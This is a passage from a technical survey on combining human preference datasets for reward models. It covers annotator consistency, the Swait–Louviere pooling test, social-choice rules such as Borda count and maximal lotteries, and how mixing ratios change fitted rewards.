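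*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later had the same people do both tasks. Three to five annotators per pair scored each response on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. The method produces part of this agreement, since annotators had just given the scores when they stated their preferences, and the team dropped outlying judgements. Yet when two responses had the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A developer who converts ratings into preferences should therefore treat a tie as missing information, not as evidence that people would split evenly.

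People also change their answers when they repeat the same comparison on a different day. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. People who pick a favoured response 80% of the time on each occasion would be expected to repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a constant reward gap of 1.39 produces that 80% rate, so this much inconsistency is compatible with stable rewards. Individual reversals between two contexts are therefore weak evidence that the contexts differ.

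Inconsistency does more harm if inconsistent annotators also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found such a lean in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Keeping only the consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that difference, though the paper's abstract presents the full 13 points as the effect of filtering. Removing the annotators who were least consistent across similar prompts changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

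Consistent annotators aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything 100 is very consistent, which could account for part of the link, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also studied ratings of single prompts, so the 18.6% doesn't carry over directly to choices between responses. Still, the result is a reason to record how each set's annotators were screened, because two sets with identical instructions could differ in strictness. Prompt wording is also worth recording, because when two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

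People may form some preferences only when asked for them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain each choice on a new page. On 200 trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and many praised the rejected response. This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since participants could no longer see both responses, and some of their explanations still described the one they had chosen. Participants also agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on these pairs only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct reason for caution about pooling.

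How a team processed the labels can matter as much as how it collected them. Wu mentions a scoring bug in the public dataset UltraFeedback. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, so two copies of the same dataset may need separate entries on the list.

### Whether the sets share anything

Suppose annotators in March preferred A to B 88% of the time, and annotators in June preferred C to D 73% of the time. The June annotators may have been less careful or had different standards, or C and D may be closer in quality. No statistical method can separate these explanations, because a smaller reward gap between C and D fits the data as well as a difference between the annotators. The three batches of Anthropic's helpfulness data have this problem, since both the responses and the pool of crowdworkers changed between batches.

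If both contexts include the same pairs of responses, differences in content can't explain a difference in preference rates. Sharing only annotators is less useful because it rules out differences between people but not differences in content. To learn which part of the context matters, a developer has to change one part at a time. Bansal and colleagues changed both the annotators and the format, so their 59.4% figure is hard to interpret.

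Researchers who study consumer and patient choices have designs that avoid this. In the survey for *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, which was about travel in Beijing, each respondent answered questions in every display format, mixed in random order. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014) gave 1,799 people 15 choices each to find out whether people's answers change as they get practised or tired. They put the same block of five choices early for some people, in the middle for others and late for the rest.

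Comparing feedback sets that share no pairs calls for caution, even though a reward model links separate pairs through the features it has learned. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets and examined which properties of a pair explained the reward model's success on it. In PRISM, where 21 language models had written the responses, the strongest factor was which of them had written the pair. The reward model had learned to favour the style of certain language models. In the other dataset, it did much worse on unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. If the responses in each feedback set come from different language models and are judged by different annotators, a reward model can easily mistake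 an effect of the language models for an effect of the annotators, or the reverse.

When two sets don't overlap, the developer can link them with a bridging batch, which is a sample of pairs from each set that people judge under the other set's conditions. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, about 350 judgements in each context are enough to detect a difference between preference rates of 60% and 70% four times out of five.

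### Scale and taste

Two feedback sets can differ because one group of annotators chose less consistently, or because the groups wanted different things. In the Bradley–Terry model, noisier judgements shrink all the reward gaps by the same factor, called the set's *scale*. Economists use *taste* for the signs and relative sizes of the gaps, which scale does not change. In this invented example, three groups compare answers A and B with answer C.

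| | Staff | Crowdworkers | App users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to C | 88 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| B preferred to C | 73 of 100 | 62 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Reward gaps, rounded | 2.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 and −0.5 |

The crowdworkers' gaps are half the size of the staff's, so the two groups differ only in scale. One reward function can describe both if it allows for the crowdworkers' extra noise. The app users differ from the staff in taste, because they prefer C to B and the staff prefer the reverse. No positive factor can therefore turn the staff's gaps of (2.0, 1.0) into the app users' gaps of (1.0, −0.5).

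It takes at least two gaps to tell a difference in scale from a difference in taste. If the crowdworkers and the app users had compared only A with C, the two groups would have looked the same.

A difference in scale is easier to deal with, but ordinary pooling can still produce the wrong ranking. Suppose all annotators agree that B is slightly better than A and that both are better than C. Careful annotators prefer A to C with log-odds of 2.0 and B to C with log-odds of 2.4. For careless annotators, the log-odds are 0.5 and 0.6. If careful annotators make 90% of the comparisons between A and C, and careless ones make 90% of those between B and C, then A beats C 85% of the time in the pooled data and B beats C only 67% of the time. The pooled fit therefore wrongly puts A above B.

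### The Swait–Louviere test

Transport and marketing researchers met this problem when they combined revealed preferences, which are people's actual purchases, with stated preferences, which are their choices among hypothetical products in a survey. *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) explains that purchases reflect real spending but cover only existing products, whereas surveys can cover any product but survey answers may not match what people buy. A pooled model assumes the same tastes in both sources and gives each its own scale. In some applications, pooled models have predicted behaviour better than models fitted to either source alone.

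To check whether the assumption of equal tastes is reasonable, researchers commonly use a likelihood-ratio test that Swait and Louviere published in 1993. It compares log-likelihoods, which for a reward model are the total training loss with the sign changed. With two feedback sets, it requires three fits:

1. Fit separate rewards to each set and add the two log-likelihoods. Call the sum L(separate).
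2. Fit one set of rewards to both sets, but multiply all the gaps in one set by a positive scale, which the fit also estimates. This gives L(scaled).
3. Fit one set of rewards to both sets with no scale. This is ordinary pooling, and gives L(pooled).

The statistic for equal taste is 2 × (L(separate) − L(scaled)). If it is too large, the sets differ in taste and the test stops. Otherwise, the statistic for equal scale is 2 × (L(scaled) − L(pooled)). (Helveston and colleagues print the formula for equal taste with its sign reversed.)

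The cutoff for each test depends on its degrees of freedom, the number of extra parameters in the larger fit. Let K be the number of independent reward gaps in each set. For one prompt, K is the number of linked responses minus one. The separate fits have 2K parameters in total and the scaled fit has K + 1, so the test of taste has K − 1 degrees of freedom. The pooled fit has K parameters, one fewer than the scaled fit, so the test of scale has one degree of freedom. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* describes the same two steps.

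With more than two sets, the test for equal tastes has (number of sets − 1) × (K − 1) degrees of freedom, where K is the number of coefficients per set. Bansback and colleagues compared early, middle and late answers and report 40 degrees of freedom. This is correct for 21 coefficients per set, because three separate fits have 63 parameters and the scaled fit has 23 (21 shared coefficients and two scales).

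Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer A to B in one context and 50 of 100 do in another.

- The separate log-likelihoods are 70 ln 0.7 + 30 ln 0.3 = −61.09 and 100 ln 0.5 = −69.31, which add up to −130.40.
- The pooled rate is 120 of 200, with a log-likelihood of 120 ln 0.6 + 80 ln 0.4 = −134.60.
- Twice the difference is 8.4.

The separate fits have two parameters and the pooled fit has one, so the test has one degree of freedom. The usual 5% threshold is then 3.84, and a statistic of 8.4 or more would occur about 0.4% of the time if the contexts had the same preference rate. The contexts differ, but one pair isn't enough to show whether they differ in scale or taste.

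The groups in the table above have two gaps each, so K − 1 is 1. For staff and crowdworkers, the statistics are 0.0 for equal taste and 10.1 for equal scale, so they differ only in scale. For staff and app users, the statistic for equal taste is 16.4. The best compromise predicts that 56% of app users will prefer B to C, but only 38% did.

### Testing a neural reward model

If a developer trains only the last layer, the ordinary test applies, with K equal to the number of features. But with 4,096 features, the test of taste has 4,095 degrees of freedom, so it is reliable only with far more than 4,095 comparisons. If the developer trains the whole network, the test is not valid, because the number of parameters no longer measures how flexibly the model can fit the data and because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

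The developer can still apply the logic of the test by training three versions of the reward model on the same network: one with a separate output layer, or head, for each feedback set, one with a single head and a scale for each set, and one with a single head and no scales. The developer then compares their loss on held-out judgements, preferably holding out whole prompts and whole annotators. If separate heads predict clearly better than a single head with scales, the sets differ in taste. If they predict worse, any difference in taste is too small to make up for having less data to train each head.

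To judge what counts as clearly better, the developer can use the single-head model with scales to generate artificial choices on the same pairs, train both versions on these choices, and repeat the process many times. The artificial sets reflect the same taste by construction, so the results show how large an advantage separate heads can gain by chance. All this is adapted by analogy from the original test and lacks its mathematical guarantees.

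Held-out loss is a better measure here than accuracy, because halving every reward gap leaves accuracy unchanged. In another experiment, Wu randomly flipped some of the HH-RLHF labels before training. Flipping 10% lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But that model's average reward gap halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at 33%. A developer who compared only accuracy could miss a large difference in label quality between two sets.

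### When the test misleads

A feedback set can pass the test for pooling because it is too noisy to show what its annotators want. Random choices are compatible with any tastes, as long as the scale is close to zero. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 people who cared about four attributes of a product and 5,000 more erratic people who cared about only two. The test rejected complete equality between the groups, with a statistic of 24.19 on 4 degrees of freedom. When the scale was allowed to differ between them, the statistic fell to 0.02 on 3 degrees of freedom, an almost perfect pass. Under the shared model, the erratic group appeared to care slightly about the two attributes it ignored.

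In a real survey of 318 people, Davis and colleagues tested the 68 whose answers looked random against the rest. Those 68 also passed the test, with a fitted scale of about 0.00000002. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting every group's scale and its rescaled preferences. A feedback set with a scale near zero contains almost no information about taste, so its agreement with another set is not evidence that the two share the same tastes.

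Careless clicking can have the opposite effect and make sets with the same taste fail the test. If 20% of the judgements in one set are coin flips, a gap of 4.0 shrinks to 2.05 and a gap of 1.0 shrinks to 0.78, so their ratio falls from 4 to 2.6. Multiplying every gap by the same factor can't reproduce that change, so with enough data the test will wrongly indicate a difference in taste. Inspecting the fitted gaps helps here, because coin flips shrink large gaps the most but never change which response is ahead.

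The test also assumes that judgements are independent. Suppose the totals of 70 of 100 and 50 of 100 cover many similar pairs, and each context had only five annotators, who made 20 judgements each. If any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the evidence is weaker by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Dividing the statistic of 8.4 by this factor gives 2.9, which is below the threshold. Helveston and colleagues found a related problem in simulated car sales. When many buyers choose from the same few sets of cars, the test can reject pooling even though tastes are the same, because every choice from a set reflects the same unmeasured features. Feedback with many judgements on a few prompts could have the same problem. To check for these problems, a developer can split a single feedback set at random, keeping each annotator's judgements together, and test the halves against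 each other. The test should reject pooling for only about 5% of such splits.

Two sets can also agree because they share a bias. In the car example, buyers care about styling, which researchers can't easily measure, and stylish cars often cost more. Purchase data may therefore make people seem less sensitive to price than they are. If survey respondents also understate their price sensitivity by a similar amount, the sets pass the test but the pooled estimate is wrong. Similarly, if confident writing sways both annotators and users, their feedback would pass the test and the reward model would learn to favour confident writing.

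Passing the test also means little when one set is much smaller or less informative than the other. Helveston and colleagues note that surveys often contain far more information than purchase records, so the pooled estimates may be close to those from the survey alone. They question whether pooling is worthwhile in such cases.

### What to do after a rejection

If the sets pass the test for equal taste but fail the test for equal scale, a single reward function is still adequate, provided training gives each source its own scale. If they fail the taste test, comparing their scales no longer makes sense, because there are no shared differences in reward to rescale. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports a failed taste test for South Africa and Zimbabwe. The statistic was 44.47, well past the threshold, so the researchers did not test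 scale and modelled the countries separately. *Preferred Attributes of Care Pathways for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea* describes a similar decision for people with a diagnosis and people at high risk, whose statistics exceeded 40.11, the threshold for 27 degrees of freedom.

Keeping the sets completely separate gives up whatever they have in common. Helveston and colleagues describe a compromise in which each source has its own coefficients for the attributes on which the sources disagree and shares coefficients for the rest. If two feedback sets disagree only about length, for example, the reward could have a shared part and a separate length term for each set. Fitting the gaps separately for different kinds of pairs can show where the sets disagree. The developer should confirm the finding on fresh judgements, since searching through many kinds of pairs will turn up some differences by chance.

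When annotators interpret a criterion differently, it is sometimes better to fix the instructions than the model. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each annotator can be consistent, so repeating questions won't reveal the different interpretations, but asking annotators how they understood the criterion might. If the feedback sets differ for this reason, the developer can rewrite the instructions and collect a new sample of judgements before deciding whether the groups want different things.

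A rejection may also reflect a difference too small to matter. With 100,000 judgements in each set, preference rates of 70% and 69% produce a statistic of about 24, although the reward gaps differ by only 0.05. The developer should check the size of the difference as well as the statistic, and whether it changes the order of any responses. A slight error in the gap may do no harm if the reward model only has to pick the best of several candidates, but reinforcement learning can magnify the error.

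## Choosing what the combined ranking should represent

When people in different contexts prefer different responses, no single ranking can match all their preferences, so the developer needs a rule for settling disagreements. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules, including those used in elections. A developer who pools the feedback and fits a Bradley–Terry model is already using a voting rule, perhaps without having chosen it. Under certain assumptions, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the other responses in the pool.

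### The default rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for data with *hidden context*, which it defines as anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The annotator's identity and the date are usually hidden context. If a developer merges helpfulness and harmlessness judgements without labelling them, the criterion becomes hidden context too. When context is hidden, training can match only the average preference rate for each pair. It can't distinguish everyone picking A 80% of the time from 80% of people always picking A and the rest always picking B.

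The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any reward. It also assumes that every pair has the same mix of hidden contexts, so it doesn't apply to cases like the one with novices and specialists.

The proof follows the earlier one for round-robins, in which people compare every pair of responses equally often. That proof showed that ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by wins. With unlimited comparisons, a response's share of wins is its Borda count, so ranking by reward also gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

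*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the result that doesn't need evenly spread pairs, only that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Opponents then count in proportion to how often they are drawn, so if a language model writes the responses, its most common answers matter most. Without independent draws, the result can fail, as in the earlier four-response example, where a response with 162 wins received a lower reward than one with 159. The result also doesn't extend to simple reward models, since linear rewards sometimes violate unanimous preferences, which Borda count always respects.

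Siththaranjan and colleagues also interpret the Borda count as an average of percentiles. In each hidden context, a response's percentile among all the responses replaces its utility, meaning how much it is worth to the person judging. A response can be at the top whether it is slightly or vastly better than the rest, so extreme likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

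Their simulation shows how much this can matter. Options lie on a line from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its position on the line. Above 0.8, half the people value it at twice its position and the other half at zero, so its average utility still equals its position. The option at 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than the one at 0.79, but its Borda count is lower (about 0.50, against 0.89) because half the people put it at the bottom. The rewards the team fitted to simulated comparisons closely followed the Borda count.

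Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness data in HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of the prompts, and the model trained only on harmlessness did so for 4%. A model trained on both still did so for 25%. They attribute this to Borda-style aggregation, in which a harmful answer can score well because it is so helpful, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

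### Why red beats blue

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the default rule with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Each person compares every pair once.

| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
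| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

The totals are the Borda scores, and red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first. The Bradley–Terry fit gives red a reward of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0, so it predicts that 58% of people will prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

If nobody had compared green with anything, blue would have won by three votes to two. Green's presence changes the winner, even though green would never win and doesn't affect anyone's opinion of red or blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. With standard RLHF, the model almost always answered "red" when all three colours were included and "blue" when green was removed.

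Near-copies of a response can have the same effect. Suppose the developer adds three shades of blue that people like about as much as the original, so they split evenly between any two blues. Red now wins 52% of its comparisons on average and the original blue wins 54%, so blue leads again. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-copy can substantially change the rewards from the standard fit. They propose giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. This matters for pooling because language models tend to write many versions of the same answer. Adding feedback on a new model's responses can therefore change the order of the old responses, even if the new judges have the same tastes as the old ones.

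Annotators can also influence a Borda ranking by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue best falsely claim to prefer green to red, red's score falls from 7 to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6.

There is still a case for red, because nobody ranks it last, whereas two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support. The usual criticism is that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Here, comparisons with green show that the two groups place red and blue at different distances from the bottom. But distance in a ranking is only a rough guide to strength of feeling, and it depends on which other responses are in the pool.

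### Other targets

A developer who doesn't want a Borda ranking can aim for something else, but the alternatives require different measurements.

| Target | What the developer must measure | Winner in the colour example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | How often each response beats the rest of the pool | Red |
| Expected utility | How much each response is worth to people, on a common scale | Depends on strength of feeling |
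| Majority rule | Which response most people prefer in each pair | Blue |
| Maximal lottery | The preference rate for each pair | Blue |
| Worst-off group | Who belongs to each group, and how well each response serves it | Depends on how well off each group is |

*Expected utility* is the average value of a response across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot for students, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when they see the information and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 1.2 units, even though 80% of users prefer a response that omits it.

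Comparisons can't reveal this. If the low-income students gained only 3 units, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.2, yet the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of expected utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. The problem remains when people's choices are partly random. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with two annotators whose choices follow different Bradley–Terry models, any method's estimate of their average rewards can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, a 60% preference rate could come from two people who each have a reward gap of 0.41, or from two people with gaps of 10 and −1.39, which average 4.3.

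However, if hidden context affects every response like independent random noise with the same distribution, the Borda order and the expected-utility order agree, under mild conditions on the noise. Ordinary carelessness may roughly fit this description, but a conflict between two groups' tastes does not.

Ratings could provide the missing information, since fitting a model to them by least squares estimates average utility. But this works only if everyone means the same thing by a rating of 8. Averaging also gives the most influence to people with the most extreme ratings. That helps the low-income students in the example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a group with extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

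*Majority rule* requires less information. A response that wins a majority against every alternative is called the Condorcet winner, which among the colours is blue. To favour such responses, a developer can collect several judgements on each pair, replace them with a single label for the majority's choice, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to these labels. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that when every pair has such a label, this method ranks responses by how many opponents they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already use majority labels because they regard disagreement as noise. Using these labels to clean the data also changes the voting rule.

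Majority rule suits cases where people should have equal say and strength of feeling is unknown or easy to exaggerate. Adding a response that loses to the Condorcet winner can't change the winner. But a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority, so the low-income students would still lose. There may also be no Condorcet winner, as in the preference cycles described earlier.

A *maximal lottery* deals with cycles by choosing a response at random, with probabilities set so that people prefer the random choice to any single alternative at least half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 100%. In the earlier cycle with majorities of 65%, 75% and 60%, the maximal lottery chooses A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30%. It chooses B least often, even though the Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled data ranked B first.

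*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method that can train a language model towards a maximal lottery. The model competes against an opponent that tries to write responses people prefer, and training uses estimated preference rates instead of a single reward. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma with a related method, it chose blue whether or not green was available. When preferences formed a symmetric cycle, it chose each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. These tests used one prompt and three possible answers, so they confirm the theory but don't show how well the method works on ordinary conversations.

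A maximal lottery may not share the outcomes fairly. If 60% of people prefer A to B, it always chooses A. Xiao and colleagues argue that a language model should instead give A 60% of the time and B 40%, so that the minority isn't ignored. They extend this to larger sets of responses by dividing people into groups with compatible preferences and averaging the groups' distributions. For the colours, the result is 60% blue and 40% red. This is fairer across the population than within any one conversation, because each person would still often get an answer they like less.

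*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility a rule can lose by relying on comparisons. It assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a person choosing between responses with utilities 0 and 1 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person judges only one pair and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average utility. Maximal lotteries achieve that guarantee. The proven guarantee for Borda count is about 16%, and its true worst case is known to be worse than that of maximal lotteries.

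The example behind the 39% limit shows why some loss is unavoidable. About 2.5% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The first response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but every pair splits evenly, so no rule can identify it from single comparisons.

The losses from standard RLHF can be much larger when the language model has to stay close to its original behaviour. In another example by Gölz and colleagues, annotators mostly compare responses A and B with a popular response C, which the language model almost never writes. Training then chooses between A and B by how well each does against C. It can favour B because a tiny minority strongly prefers it, even if a large majority mildly prefers A. Something similar could happen when a developer reuses feedback on responses from an older model.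 Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this setting because it compares responses only with alternatives that the language model is allowed to produce.

A developer could also try to protect the *worst-off group* by choosing the response with the highest value for the group it serves least well. This requires knowing who belongs to each group and how well off each group is. Suppose the advice is worth 10 to high-income students and 0 to low-income students without the Pell Grant information, and 9 and 10, respectively, with it. Including the information raises the lowest value from 0 to 9. But if the values for high-income students were instead −5 without it and −6 with it, including it would reduce the lowest value from −5 to −6. The differences within each group are the same in both cases, and comparisons show only differences, so the developer needs another way to set a common zero point.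 This target is appealing when mistakes could seriously harm a small group, but it can also let a very small group determine the result for everyone. Distributional preference learning offers a cautious alternative that doesn't require group labels.

### The price of additivity

The choice of rule also affects what happens when feedback sets are merged. *Reinforcement* requires that if two groups of people have at least one winner in common, the winners for the combined group are exactly the ones they share. It resembles order preservation but concerns only the winners.

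Borda count satisfies reinforcement if everyone ranks the same complete list. A response's combined score is the sum of its scores in the two groups, so a response with the highest score in both also has the highest total. Expected utility satisfies reinforcement for the same reason. Scoring rules, such as Borda count, give each response a fixed number of points for each position in a person's ranking. Young proved in 1975 that only scoring rules satisfy reinforcement while also treating all people and all responses alike and letting a large enough group decide the outcome.

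Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner can't satisfy reinforcement in general. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) gives a short proof with nine people.

| Group | Rankings | Majorities |
|---|---|---|
| First six | Two each of A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B | A over B, B over C and C over A, all 4–2 |
| Other three | Two of A, C, B; one of C, A, B | A over C 2–1, A over B 3–0 |
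| All nine | All of the above | C over A 5–4, C over B 5–4 |

The first group has a cycle, so majority rule doesn't determine its winner, but the voting rule still has to choose at least one response. Suppose it chooses A. A is also the Condorcet winner in the second group, so reinforcement requires A to win in the combined group. But C is the Condorcet winner in the combined group, which is a contradiction. If the voting rule chooses B or C from the cycle instead, relabelling the responses in the second group produces the same problem. Borda count avoids the contradiction by electing A with 11 points to C's 10, although five of the nine people prefer C to A.

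Brandt and colleagues used a computer search to show that the smallest group in which the conflict arises has eight people. Five are enough if the rule must treat all people and all responses alike. The conflict therefore doesn't require a large or unusual group, though the proofs don't show how often it would arise in real feedback.

One solution is to choose a whole ranking instead of a winner. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with the most individual pairwise judgements. In *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018) restate reinforcement for this setting as the requirement that, if two groups share at least one best ranking, the best rankings for the combined group are exactly the shared ones. Kemeny's rule satisfies this because the counts of agreements are added across groups. It also puts a Condorcet winner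 first whenever one exists. Young and Levenglick proved that no other rule has both properties while treating all responses alike.

The nine-person example shows how it avoids the conflict. For the first six people, the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B tie for best, with 10 agreements each. For the other three, the best ranking is A, C, B, with 8 agreements. A comes first in both A, B, C and A, C, B, but these are different rankings, so reinforcement for rankings doesn't apply. In the combined group, C, A, B wins with 17 agreements, one more than A, C, B.

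This guarantee is of limited use for pooling feedback. Feedback sets with many responses will rarely share a best ranking, and when they don't, Kemeny's rule can reverse the order of two responses even if the sets agree on it. The rule also doesn't show how far apart responses are in reward, and it can't score new ones. Checking every possible ranking quickly becomes impractical, since even ten responses have over 3.6 million possible rankings.

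Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict differently. If the same lottery does at least as well as every alternative in both groups, it also does so in the combined group, because the margins of victory add. In the nine-person example, the lottery for the first group gives each response a one-third chance, while the lottery for the second always chooses A. Both can choose A, but they are different lotteries, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Lang and colleagues show that rules that minimise the dissatisfaction of the worst-off person satisfy only a weak version of reinforcement, in which at least one outcome that was best for both groups remains among the best for the combined group, but outcomes that weren't best for both may also be included.

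### Adapting the axioms to reward models

Elections have a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) therefore use scores to restate consistency, their name for a requirement similar to reinforcement. If every reward model trained on feedback from a sufficiently large subset of people scores response A above response B by more than some margin, the model trained on everyone's feedback must do the same. The requirement applies to unseen responses as well as those in the training data, and the margin excludes tiny differences.

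Every reward model satisfies this definition as literally stated, because the whole population is a sufficiently large subset of itself, so the condition already includes the conclusion. For merging feedback, a more useful version would consider only the sets being merged. If the model trained on each set puts A above B by more than the margin, the pooled model should too. The earlier reversals show that a pooled model can fail this test. The margin also needs care when the sets differ in scale.

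Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite violating so many of these requirements, because developers usually collect only one judgement per pair. If every pair of responses has exactly one judgement, each observed preference rate is either 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda count depends only on how many opponents it beat. Borda count and the Copeland rule then give the same order, so if one response beats all the others in the data, it gets the highest reward.

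The mathematics is sound, but the "majority" on each pair is one person's judgement. If a randomly chosen person judges each pair in the colour example, red beats both other colours 40% of the time, blue does so 36% of the time, and the three judgements form a cycle the other 24%. The reward model correctly finds the winner in its data, but that winner is more often red, even though most people prefer blue. If the same question appears in many prompts and the reward model learns from all of them together, the judgements average out and the model learns the Borda order again. The assumption also requires a judgement on every pair, but many datasets have only one pair per prompt.

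Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental" and attribute it to limited budgets. They recommend majority labels if developers start collecting several judgements per pair. Halpern and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for RLHF's success, that it has worked well on tasks where annotators mostly agree. When nearly everyone prefers the same response to all the others, Borda count and majority rule both choose it.

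## Training one reward model on the combined data

The simplest way to use several feedback sets is to shuffle them together and train one reward model, without labelling which set each judgement came from. This approach is still common. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models, Nvidia trained a reward model on a mixture of 82,000 pairs. About 10,000 came from the public dataset HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3, which also covers code and languages other than English. Nvidia supplied the rest, including pairs in which a strong language model wrote a deliberately bad response and a weaker one wrote a good response.

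A developer who trains one reward model on the combined data still has to decide how much of each dataset to use, how much weight to give each judgement, and whether to account for some sources being noisier than others. These decisions can change which response ranks first.

### What the loss fits

As Pukdee and colleagues proved, training brings the predicted preference rates as close as possible to the observed ones on average, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons. For a pair with observed rate p and predicted rate q, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

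p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart.

If some reward function matches every observed rate, it brings every divergence to zero and the weights don't matter. If none does, training can only reduce errors on some pairs by leaving errors on others, and it allows larger errors on pairs that people rarely compared.

More data doesn't remove these errors. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices among 16 items, first with preference rates that fit the Bradley–Terry model and then with altered rates that no rewards could match. They chose the alterations so that the best-fitting rewards stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards came close to the best-fitting ones in both cases. But the predicted preference rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered data, compared with 2.8 for the original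 data.

The mixing ratio, meaning the share of the data that comes from each set, therefore affects the ranking. This can happen even if the preference rates for every pair are the same in both sets. Suppose that in both sets people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 75%. Comparing A and B directly gives A a reward 0.20 higher than B's, but comparing each with C gives B a reward 0.69 higher than A's. In the first set, 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, with 10% for each of the other pairs. In the second, 20% are between A and B, with 40% for each of the others.

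| Share of comparisons from the first set | Fitted reward of A minus that of B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 25% | −0.06 |
| 0% | −0.21 |

The order of A and B changes when the first set's share falls below 38%. People's preferences are the same in every row, and only how often they compared each pair changes. When preferences on a pair also differ between the sets, the mixing ratio changes both the weight on that pair and the preference rate the model is trained to match.

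### Why a union of two good sets can fit badly

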